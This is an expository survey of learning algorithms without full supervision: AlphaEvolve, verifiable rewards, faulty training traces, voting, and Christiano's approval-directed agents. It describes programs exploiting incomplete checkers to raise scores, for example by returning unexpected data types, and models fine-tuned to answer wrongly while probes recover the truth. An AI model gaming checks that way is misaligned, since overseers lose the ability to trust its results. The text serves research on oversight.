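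Schutz and colleagues also tried adding links to a network so that it stays connected when nodes fail, a problem with no strong algorithm to copy. A program can score a finished design, though this takes a lot of computation. GNARL learned from this score alone and did about as well as a system built specifically for the problem. Someone still had to define the basic steps, which they regard as a limitation.

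### Searching for the program itself

An automatic checker can also score programs written by a language model. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs and runs and scores each one. A language model then rewrites some of the better programs, and the cycle repeats. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with methods such as TTT-Discover, which adapt the model's weights to the problem. AlphaEvolve does not change the weights, so the result is a program that people can read.

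Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

In most of the later experiments in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), each program searches for a mathematical object, such as a dense packing, within a fixed time. The checker only has to score the object, even if the program wouldn't work on any other problem. AlphaEvolve, the system used in the paper, did best when the score could improve gradually. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, a score based on the distances between them worked better than counting how many touched. But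 partial credit doesn't always help. Zaremba and colleagues found that rewarding a controller for the probability it gave to the right digit slowed training.

Georgiev and colleagues also report that experts in a problem always got better results from AlphaEvolve than other users. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small sets of points with a certain geometric property and found only large ones. After the researchers told it how small such a set could be, it found much better ones almost immediately and eventually matched that size.

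The approach has spread since then. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several related systems, including ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides an open-source version. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that its own system has been used in chip design and in electricity grids, where changes to a graph neural network raised the share of problems with a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. An update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) says that the system became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026.

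A checker can also be used to train the language model directly, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one common version, the model writes several answers to a problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight are wrong, the group provides no signal. Every word in an answer receives the same credit, so training also reinforces a wrong step if the final result happens to be right. This could be one reason the search traces of some maze transformers became less valid when Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded only correct paths.

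### Labels from small instances

For small inputs, a checker can replace a reference algorithm, because a computer can try every possible answer. In the minimum vertex cover problem, for example, the task is to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph. A graph with 16 nodes has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets to check, but one with 64 nodes has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to try. The trainer can label small graphs exactly, train a network on them and hope that what it learns also works on large ones.

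Schutz and colleagues trained GNARL on exact solutions for 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes, which they computed with a solver that is faster than trying every set. On graphs of 1,024 nodes, GNARL's covers scored about 5% better than those of a standard approximation algorithm. Training on rewards alone worked slightly better than training on exact solutions. The comparison doesn't show how close either training method came to the smallest possible cover.

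In the travelling salesperson problem, the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Schutz and colleagues could compare the results with the shortest tours. Training used up to 20 cities, and the table shows how much longer each method's tours were than the shortest ones.

| Cities | Trained on optimal tours | Trained on rewards alone | Christofides, a hand-written method |
|---|---|---|---|
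| 40 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| 200 | 6.4% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 11.8% | 45.2% | 12.2% |

The labels were exact, but the rule the network learned from them gets worse as the number of cities grows. At 1,000 cities, it has lost almost all its advantage over a method from 1976.

A rule that is right on every small case can still be wrong on larger ones. For example, if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at one point inside the circle, then one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling fits all five labels, but six points give 31 regions, not 32. A network that had learned to double would have a perfect training score on one to five points, and the mistake could not be detected from those labels.

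Georgiev and colleagues faced this problem when they asked AlphaEvolve for programs that work at every size. Showing it solutions only for small sizes often led to more general programs. But when it reproduced a construction from a published paper, it also added small improvements that happened to work well for small prime numbers. The researchers therefore looked for proofs. One problem asks for the smallest set that contains a line in every direction, in a grid of p × p × p points where counting starts again at zero after p − 1. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

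p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, an AI system for mathematical reasoning, wrote a proof, and another system, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer can check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

Sometimes success on small cases can help prove that a learned program works at every size. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pillars, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Pierrot and colleagues trained AlphaNPI on two disks. Its network received only five yes-or-no facts, which are the same at the start for two disks as for any larger number. One common solution for two disks has eight steps, two of which call the program itself to move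 the smaller disks. If those calls succeed with n − 1 disks, the network receives the same facts and takes the same eight steps with n disks, so by induction it solves the puzzle for every larger number of disks. The proof depends on knowing how the network works and what it receives, not just on its score, and it doesn't apply to networks that solved two disks in another way.

### What an incomplete checker rewards

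All of these methods assume that the checker accepts only right answers. Suppose a sorting checker tests whether the numbers are in order, whether there are as many as in the input and whether they have the same sum. For [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], it would accept a wrong output:

| Output | In order | Five numbers | Sum of 15 | Same numbers as the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
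| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program that writes the average of the list over and over would pass the first three tests on every input, so testing on longer lists wouldn't help. Only the last column shows that the program is wrong. It is also simpler than a sorting program, so training is likely to find it first.

Georgiev and colleagues found gaps like this in their own checkers. Some problems require a function that is never negative, but a program can test it at only a finite number of points. A checker that tests only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would accept cos(20πx), which equals 1 at each of those points but −1 halfway between them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studies how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, describes programs that raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the checker handled incorrectly.

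A score can also mislead without any such trick. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The evolved designs improved less on the test measures than their search scores had suggested.

A checker must cover every requirement if the program can write any output, but it may be able to skip some if the learner's actions are limited. AlphaNPI can only change a list by swapping two of its numbers, so it can't replace them with copies of their average, and the checker only has to test whether the list is in order. GNARL can't choose a city that is already in the tour, so its reward only has to measure the tour's length.

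## Why does step-by-step supervision fail when nothing can be checked?

Suppose a city wants a neural network to design its transit system, and the trainer wants to reward each correct step of the computation. No existing program produces good designs, and no procedure can score a finished one. The trainer then faces several problems, and solving one doesn't solve the others.

### There are no steps to copy

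Attention supervision needs a target that puts the attention weight on the position the intended algorithm reads. For addition, the experimenter finds this position by running the school method, but for the transit system it is undefined until someone has an algorithm to run.

Knowing what a good result looks like doesn't determine the steps for reaching it. Insertion sort and selection sort produce the same sorted list through different steps, so an experimenter chooses which steps to teach by picking one of the two programs. When no reference implementation exists, the experimenter has no program to take the steps from.

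The trainer can still get labels. An expert could watch the controller and mark each step as good or bad, or the trainer could write a rough planning program and use its traces as labels. Both methods produce enough labels for training, but nobody can confirm that the labels are right.

### What a step means depends on the steps that follow

Christiano illustrated the difficulty of grading single steps with an instruction to write a value to memory location 1724. An observer can see the value and the location, but the location's meaning depends on how the controller's later steps use it.

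Suppose a controller has to add 58 and 67 and also report the largest digit in the two numbers, so the right answers are 125 and 8. After the units column, it has to remember that the carry is 1 and that the largest digit so far is 8. It has two memory cells, A and B. One way of continuing, π₁, reads A as the carry and B as the largest digit. Another, π₂, does the reverse.

| Written after the units column | Final answer if π₁ follows | Final answer if π₂ follows |
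|---|---|---|
| 1 in A, 8 in B | 125 and 8 | 195 and 6 |
| 8 in A, 1 in B | 195 and 6 | 125 and 8 |

Writing 1 to A is correct if later steps read A as the carry, but wrong if they read it as the largest digit so far. In the second case, the controller adds 5 + 6 + 8 = 19 in the tens column.

A rule for choosing actions, such as π₁, is called a policy. Write Q^π(s, a) for the value of an action, as in Q-learning, when policy π chooses all the later ones. If a is "write 1 to A and 8 to B", and a right answer scores 1, then

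Q^π₁(s, a) = 1 and Q^π₂(s, a) = 0.

The action "write 1 to A" has no value until we specify the controller's policy, π. A reference implementation specifies it, because the program that writes the carry to A also reads it from there later. A result checker leaves π open but rejects runs in which the controller writes by one convention and reads by the other, so training can settle on either convention. Without a reference implementation or a checker, an expert who marks "write 1 to A" as good is guessing what the controller will do next, unless the design fixes in advance what each cell means.

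Steps written in words are easier to interpret, but a teacher's guidance on them can become unreliable when the student's earlier steps are wrong. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a solution, and a teacher model provides a probability for every possible next word given what the student has written so far. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cut 85 wrong solutions at different points and had the teacher continue them. The teacher could usually solve these problems by itself, but as the student's part got longer, the share of correct continuations fell from 82% to 29%, and the share ending in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%.

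The teacher's next word is therefore a label for how to continue from a mistake rather than how to avoid it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes the same problem and warns that such labels may even reinforce the student's error.

### A faulty program passes on its faults

A network trained to copy an unverified program may learn the program's bugs. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to make the same mistakes as algebra students. One of these mistakes is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, which turns 2(x + 3) = 10 into 2x + 3 = 10 and gives x = 3.5 instead of 2.

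Three language models that initially solved at least 90% of equations correctly were trained on up to 3,200 traces of a single mistake. With enough traces, the models usually made the mistake on more than 90% of the problems where it could occur. When trained only on the wrong final answers, they made it on fewer than 30%. Training on the steps makes a faulty algorithm easier to learn, just as it does a correct one.

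Liu and colleagues use the term "misconception accuracy" for the percentage agreement between a network and a faulty program. A trainer who believed the program was correct would calculate the same percentage and call it accuracy. Agreement with an unverified program measures how faithfully the network reproduces that program, including any bugs.

The models also got worse at equations where the mistake didn't apply, so they made errors that the program didn't. Adding correct examples, in some cases only one for every four faulty ones, largely prevented this, but a trainer without a correct program has no such examples to add.

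Random errors in the labels do much less harm than a bug. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, trained a language model on written traces of addition in which they had changed digits at random after finishing the computation. The model still learned to add perfectly with 70% of the digits corrupted in every trace, but failed completely at 90%. This is roughly what we would expect if a corrupted digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine. At 70% corruption, the right digit appears 30% of the time and each wrong digit about 8%, whereas at 90% all ten digits are equally common.

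Havrilla and Iyer then introduced the errors during the computation, so that later steps built on them. This did more damage, and at error rates above 50% the model learned none of the tasks. A bug's errors also spread to later steps. And because a bug produces the same wrong value whenever the same situation arises, collecting more traces doesn't average the errors out.

Some faults do not transfer from teacher to student. *ErrOPD* (2026) used on-policy distillation with a teacher that makes a particular error. Students that already made the error in at least 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps, but a student that never made it did not learn it. The threshold varied between models.

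Faulty traces can also be useful. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on a stronger model's failed solutions did better than models fine-tuned on human-written solutions, and suggests this is partly because many steps in the failed solutions are correct. In a more extreme case, the shuffled A\* traces helped some transformers find paths through mazes.

Training can repair the damage from faulty traces if right answers are available. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained a small language model on solutions to school maths problems and inserted errors into a growing share of them. When every solution was corrupted, the share of test problems the model could solve within two attempts fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Further training with a reward for correct final answers raised it to about 60%, almost exactly the level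 that models trained on error-free solutions reached after the same further training. Starting with even eight three-line examples with wrong sums worked better than starting with none, which suggests that the model had mainly learned how to lay out a solution. But this recovery required a result checker, which the designer of the transit system doesn't have.

### Errors accumulate unseen

Even perfect labels would leave the network with a small error rate. If it gets each step right with probability p, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. At an error rate of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 steps has no errors with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to calculate the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

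H = ln s / ln p.

For s = 50%, this gives 693 steps at an error rate of 0.1% and 6,931 at 0.01%. With a result checker, the trainer could identify the failed runs and discard them. Without one, the 63% of runs that contain a mistake may look just like the others.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable whatever happened before, and that no later step repairs a mistake. Some algorithms do repair mistakes. Newton's method finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing x with (x + 2/x)/2. Starting from 1.5, the next value is 1.4167. If the network writes 1.9 instead, the following steps give 1.4763, 1.4155 and 1.4142, so the mistake only delays the answer. In long addition, by contrast, no later step restores a lost carry.

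Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best in this test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. When the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned in writing before answering didn't have this problem, and the best of them completed more than 2,100 steps in a single response.

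### What voting can correct

Repeating each step several times can push the error rate down dramatically. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each move was a separate request containing only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer competes against a single wrong one, it wins with probability

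pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so a run of a million steps succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the same run would almost certainly fail. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and completed all the moves without an error.

The formula requires independent errors and a right answer that is more common than any wrong one. When p is 0.4, a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time and a lead of ten only 2%, so extra votes make the result less accurate. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that many reasoning mistakes are systematic rather than random.

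In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show how voting can fail in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places. The models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Pushkin and Abbé therefore added lookahead. If repeated answers disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system takes a new vote among these predictions. A prediction from the previous position counts only if it repeats the move already made.

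| Model and puzzle size | Moves | Solved with voting | Solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |

Voting worked for a million moves in one puzzle but failed at 255 in another, so the number of steps matters less than whether any step has a systematic error. Lookahead corrects some of these errors without using a known answer. But the system accepts a move immediately if all the first answers agree, so it also accepts unanimous mistakes.

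In both puzzles, the experimenters also wrote the correct strategy into the prompt, so they could estimate error rates in advance and identify the difficult moves afterwards. Voting needs no reference implementation, but without one we wouldn't know whether p is 0.999 or 0.4.

### Progress can't be measured

A trainer who solved all these difficulties would have trouble proving it, because a test set needs right answers as much as a training set does. Without them, the trainer can measure how closely the network matches its labels, but that match can improve while the network gets worse at the task. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's during training while its accuracy on new problems fell. The researchers noticed the drop only because they had the answers to those problems.

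Researchers usually work around this problem by choosing a task with known answers and withholding them from the trainer. In an approach called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model on a task they can't judge well, and experts then score the result. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a similar situation artificially by fine-tuning language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For addition, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 58 + 67 = 225 counts as true.

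Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. Averaged over the models and tasks, the best method recovered 75% of the difference in performance between following Bob's rule and following the truth.

This result shows that a model can hold the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. But the experimenters could measure the 75% only because they knew the true answers. Applying the method to transit design would mean assuming it works equally well there, and nobody could test that assumption on the designs themselves. Scores on small instances that a computer can solve exactly have the same limitation when the real problem is much larger.

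### How much partial checks help

Nearly every task has some condition that all correct answers must meet, so it is rare that nothing can be checked. For example, a planner can test whether a transit design stays within its budget, whether two trains ever need the same track at once, and whether the travel times match the timetable. These checks are partial, so it is important to know which errors they miss.

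Suppose we couldn't add but knew three facts about sums. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change the sum. The sum's last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Adding up a number's digits, and repeating until one digit remains, gives 4 for both 58 and 67, so it must give 4 + 4 = 8 for their sum. The table applies these checks to four programs.

| Program's answer to 58 + 67 | Same after swapping | Ends in 5 | Digits reduce to 8 |
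|---|---|---|---|
| 115 (ignores carries) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 152 (exchanges the last two digits) | Yes | No | Yes |
| 215 (exchanges the first two digits) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 125 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each extra check can catch more errors, and enough of them would amount to a full result checker. But nothing in the table shows that 215 is wrong. If these checks served as the reward, training could converge on that program, as with the incomplete checkers in AlphaEvolve's experiments.

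The first column is a consistency check, which compares a program's answers with each other. All three faulty programs pass it because they make the same mistake in both directions. Mallen and colleagues also tested probes that learned from consistency instead of labels. One method rewards a probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. A probe that gives a true statement 0.1 and its negation 0.9 meets this condition, so a probe that is always wrong can be as consistent as one that is always right. They had to use true labels to decide whether a high probability meant true or false. Even then, two such methods trained on all the questions recovered only 15% and 36% of the difference.

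Spot checks, where an expert examines a random sample of steps, can estimate the average error rate but can rarely show that a long run has no mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100 steps contains a mistake only about 10% of the time. To be 95% confident that runs of 1,000 steps are flawless 99% of the time, the expert would have to examine about 300,000 steps and find no mistakes. A random sample is also likely to miss a single difficult move like those in Checkers Jumping. Spot checks still require the expert to know what each step means.

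Recognising a mistake may be easier than avoiding it, which is the best reason to expect more from partial checks. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher pointed out errors in the student's work without seeing the right answer. As the student's partial solution got longer, the teacher became much worse at continuing it, but the share of its objections that were valid stayed stable. However, the test didn't measure how many errors the teacher overlooked.

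Very crude checks can also help. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. A system that votes benefits more from removing these shared errors than from a slightly higher average accuracy.

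Partial checks therefore help most by stopping random errors from accumulating, and help less against a bug that happens to satisfy them. They don't supply the missing trace, but a check on internal values can partly determine what a step means. A rule that cell A may contain only 0 or 1 would reject the 8 in the 58 + 67 example and push the controller towards storing its carry there. The rule would still accept a 0 when the carry should be 1, and whoever writes it must already know that the algorithm needs a carry.

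## Can a reviewer score each step without seeing the result?

A rule that cell A may contain only 0 or 1 partly determines what the cell means. Christiano's 2016 proposal specifies the rest by having the controller store phrases, such as "the carry from the units column is 1", instead of bare numbers. A reviewer who can read the phrases can judge the next step without a reference implementation, a result checker or the final result. Christiano calls a system that chooses its actions by such judgements "approval-directed".

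### Scoring a single step

At each step, the controller observes a state s and proposes an action a. The reviewer looks at both and gives a score r(s, a), for example between 0 and 1. The controller learns to choose

a\* = argmaxₐ E[r(s, a)],

the action with the highest expected score. Later scores don't count. This is the Q-learning rule of Zaremba and colleagues with γ set to 0:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r(s, a) − Q(s, a)].

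Without the term for future rewards, Q(s, a) settles near the average score for action a in state s. Credit assignment is no longer a problem, because there is no final reward to divide among the steps. The controller can also start learning before it finds a complete solution by chance, since a good first step can earn a high score even if the computation goes wrong later.

The reviewer can think ahead when scoring a step. For example, starting an addition in the units column deserves a high score because the later columns will need the carry. But these judgments about later steps rely on the reviewer's own understanding, and training never corrects them using the actual results.

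Unlike teacher forcing, this method can use the controller's own runs, because the reviewer can score a step even if it starts from a mistaken state.

Scoring every step by hand would take far too long, so *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a post from Christiano's blog on AI control, describes a more practical procedure. The controller proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system simply carries it out. In the other 1% of cases, a second network decides whether to challenge the action. If it does, a person scores both the action and the challenge as +1 or −1, and the controller proposes a new action. The controller proposes each action before the system decides whether to review it, so training pushes it to choose every action as if someone will score it. The person can also consult other approval-directed systems, which is a step towards automating the reviewer.

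The size of the scores matters when the reviewer may know something the controller doesn't. In one of Christiano's examples, the controller assigns a 1% chance to a bridge collapsing and expects the reviewer to know whether it will. If the reviewer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected score of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the controller crosses. If the reviewer instead gives an unnecessary detour 0.999, because it wastes only a little time, the detour has the higher expected score and the controller takes it.

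### A memory made of phrases

For this kind of scoring, Christiano requires that the reviewer can understand the state and that the state's meaning doesn't depend on what the controller does next. An LSTM's memory consists of hundreds of numbers that nobody can read. The cells in the 58 + 67 example are readable but have no fixed meaning. If the controller instead writes "the carry is 1" and "the largest digit so far is 8", the reviewer can check both statements immediately. A later step that uses the 8 as a carry is a mistake, regardless of what the controller usually does.

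Christiano's format for such a memory is called annotated functional programming. Functional programming is a style in which a program creates new values but never changes existing ones. The annotations are phrases that describe what each value is.

The basic unit is a term, a phrase with slots that contain pointers to other terms. For example, the list 7, 2, 9 consists of nested terms:

- The list with first element 7 and remaining elements P.
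- P is the list with first element 2 and remaining elements Q.
- Q is the list with first element 9 and remaining elements R.
- R is the empty list.

"The list with first element … and remaining elements …" is a constructor, a template that produces a term when its slots are filled. Numbers are terms too. A view of a term shows its phrase but hides what the pointers lead to. Even a list of a million elements has the view "the list with first element #1 and remaining elements #2", where #1 and #2 are pointers, so the reviewer reads only a few words however large the data is.

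The controller has five to seven registers, each of which can hold one term, and it sees only the views of those terms. It has five possible actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| No-op | Changes nothing |
| Clear | Empties a register |
| Examine | Follows a pointer and puts the term it leads to in a register |
| Query | Sends a question to a fresh copy of the controller and puts the reply in a register |
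| Return | Sends a term back as the answer and ends this copy's work |

A new copy starts with only the question. It can follow the pointers in the question, but it can't see the other registers of the copy that asked.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of Christiano's ideas by the research organisation Ought, uses these nested terms as messages between people who each work for a few minutes. In one example, each passage of a book comes with a pointer to the next, so someone can begin a summary without receiving the whole text.

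Existing terms never change, because a change could affect distant parts of the computation that the reviewer can't see. In Ought's version, each worker only has to return the reply that is most helpful to whoever asked. Christiano similarly points out that each ordinary program has its own conventions about which parts of memory may change and when, and a controller would have to know them from the start. Clearing a register is safer because it affects only one copy, although that copy can no longer see what the register contained.

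### Counting three elements

Suppose the controller has to find the length of the list 7, 2, 9 and can build numbers from two constructors, "zero" and "one more than …". Copy A receives the question "What is the length of #1?" and stores it in its first register. The other copies receive the same question, but each copy numbers its own pointers, so #1 points to a different, shorter list in each of them. The table shows what the remaining registers contain before each action.

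| Step | Copy and its list | View of the other registers | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 7, 2, 9 | Empty | Examine #1 |
| 2 | A: 7, 2, 9 | List with first element #2 and remaining elements #3 | Query "What is the length of #3?" |
| 3 | B: 2, 9 | Empty | Examine #1 |
| 4 | B: 2, 9 | List with first element #2 and remaining elements #3 | Query "What is the length of #3?" |
| 5 | C: 9 | Empty | Examine #1 |
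| 6 | C: 9 | List with first element #2 and remaining elements #3 | Query "What is the length of #3?" |
| 7 | D: no elements | Empty | Examine #1 |
| 8 | D: no elements | The empty list | Return "zero" |
| 9 | C: 9 | The list from step 6, and the reply "zero" | Return "one more than" the reply |
| 10 | B: 2, 9 | The list from step 4, and the reply "one more than #4" | Return "one more than" the reply |
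| 11 | A: 7, 2, 9 | The list from step 2, and the reply "one more than #4" | Return "one more than" the reply |

The final answer is one more than one more than one more than zero, which is 3. At steps 10 and 11, the two copies get the same view, although the replies stand for 1 and 2. Each copy can add one without access to the number the reply stands for.

At step 2, the reviewer could give a high score to querying the length of #3 and a low score to a no-op, which would waste time. Returning "zero" would be wrong, because the view shows that the list has a first element. Asking for the length of #2 would also be wrong, because the phrase identifies #2 as an element, not the rest of the list. The reviewer can judge all this without knowing what #3 contains.

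These 11 steps involve only five different views. A list of n elements takes 3n + 2 steps, but the controller gets the same five views however long the list is. If it chooses correctly in all five, it can count a list of any length. Recursive NPI had the same advantage, but Cai and colleagues checked the network's choices against a reference implementation, while here the reviewer decides which choices are right.

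### From correct steps to a correct answer

Christiano's case for scoring steps separately is that if every step is correct given the replies it relies on, the final answer will be correct too, so nobody has to compare it with anything. For the list, this follows by induction. Copy D correctly returns zero for the empty list. If the controller returns the right length for every list of n − 1 elements, then when it is given a list of n elements and queries the length of the rest, the reply is right, and adding one gives the right length for the whole list.

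The argument depends on several premises:

- The replies to queries are right. To establish this, we need a chain of queries that eventually reaches questions the controller can answer directly. A copy that answered "What is the length of #1?" by asking the same question again would never finish.
- The reviewer never gives the highest score to a wrong step.
- The question can be decomposed into easier ones, and someone can recognise a good decomposition from the view alone.
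- The controller chooses the step that the reviewer would score highest, even in views that the reviewer never scored.

One wrong reply can make the result wrong. In one of Ought's examples, a worker calculates 351 × 5,019 by asking for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then adding 5,019 to the two replies. The correct replies, 1,505,700 and 250,950, give 1,761,669. If the second reply were 250,590, the worker could add everything correctly and still return 1,761,309. A reviewer scoring the addition would have no reason to mark it down.

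The chance of at least one such mistake grows with the number of steps. Repeated views partly protect against this, because a controller that reliably handles all five views will not make more mistakes on a longer list. A task that produces a new view at almost every step doesn't have this protection.

Ought suggests keeping each worker's notes and reply open to revision so that such mistakes can be corrected. If someone corrects 250,590, the system marks the addition that used it as out of date and asks another worker to redo it. Someone must still notice the error, and someone or something must decide which notes to look at next.

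Some failures may not appear in any one step. Ought worries that every worker could act sensibly on what they see while the computation as a whole goes wrong. It proposes a command that turns the entire tree of questions into a term, so that workers can ask about it, for example whether the computation searched through more than a million possibilities. But answering questions about a huge computation while seeing only a small part of it is difficult, and Ought acknowledges that this may require the ability the system is supposed to provide.

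### People who judged one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge a larger argument about a film review from its separate steps. An expert read the whole review and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported this claim with simpler claims, and those with quotes, and another expert added quotes as counterevidence. Each judge saw only one step. If the step went from the simpler claims to the main one, the judge had to assume that the simpler claims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was, much as a reviewer assumes that the replies to queries are right.

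The system accepted a claim only if the combined judgements approved every step. The 49 arguments averaged 4.2 steps each, with about seven or eight judgements per step. The system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

These figures overstate the accuracy, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judgements after seeing the data. Using the median judgement with a threshold of 75% would have reduced the accuracy to 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe the claims they saw, including false ones.

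Ought also examined the nine false claims that the system accepted under another set of rules. In eight of them, the judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made this clear, but it was hard to convey in a 200-character quote.

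This is a problem for the locality argument, because a step can look right in a view that leaves out the evidence against it. Adding more evidence to the view would help, but would give the judge more to read. The experiment doesn't show how well people would judge steps in annotated functional programming, where a phrase like "the rest of the list" is much more precise than a figurative remark about a film. Also, nobody trained a network on the judges' scores. But most tasks without a result checker are more like interpreting a review than counting a list.

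### What readable steps cost

The main drawback Christiano concedes is that each step has to take several sentences as input and produce several as output. The addition controller for 47 + 85 needed a table of at most 484 entries. If each of five registers could be empty or hold any of 1,000 phrases, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible views, even ignoring the different ways to connect their pointers. The controller therefore has to interpret phrases well enough to respond sensibly to new combinations.

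This requirement was hard to meet in 2016, when most networks that learned algorithms handled one symbol or a few numbers at a time. Language models now routinely turn sentences into sentences, and the one that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi made each move from a short written description. But running a large network to add one to a number still takes far more computation than looking up an entry in a table, and counting a million elements this way would take three million such steps.

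Christiano also notes that there are far fewer records of which actions a particular person approves of than of which actions led to which results. He doesn't think this always makes approval harder to use. For example, in a program he was writing, he had to decide when to use each of two methods, and a simple rule gave mediocre results. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice.

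Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of Christiano's approach, objects that if we could inspect individual steps of thought and recognise the properties that add up to an intelligent, trustworthy system, we would already know enough to build the system directly. He is right in the list example, because anyone who can score all five views correctly can write the program. But people can often recognise a good choice without being able to state a general rule for it, and Christiano's labels would have used that ability. The objection is strongest for steps that people can't judge reliably.

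### Steps the reviewer doesn't understand

A controller may propose a good step for a reason the reviewer can't see. Suppose it requests the remainder after dividing one hidden number by another. The reviewer can read the request, but the right score depends on whether the remainder will be useful. A reviewer who doesn't know that will either reject good steps or approve them on trust.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that the reviewer needs to know everything the system knows, but nothing more. Suppose a system has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The reviewer has to take account of any evidence the system has, but doesn't have to find out which box holds the diamond. This is much easier than judging the final result of a long plan, but it becomes demanding as soon as the system knows more than the reviewer.

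Christiano suggests training systems to explain their proposals and letting the reviewer consult other systems about the explanations. This requires a system to be nearly as good at explaining an action as at choosing it, which he calls explicability. He admits that this is a "tall order". For example, it is much easier to train a network to fly a drone by rewarding good flights than to train it to explain why a particular motor movement is right at a given moment.

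Yudkowsky doubts that written reasoning can contain everything that matters. Someone who can talk about the board game Go but can't learn from playing it lacks an important part of intelligence. A reviewer might approve the step "learn an intuition for Go by playing" without knowing what the player will learn. In annotated functional programming, examining, querying and returning terms may not be a practical way to reproduce such an intuition.

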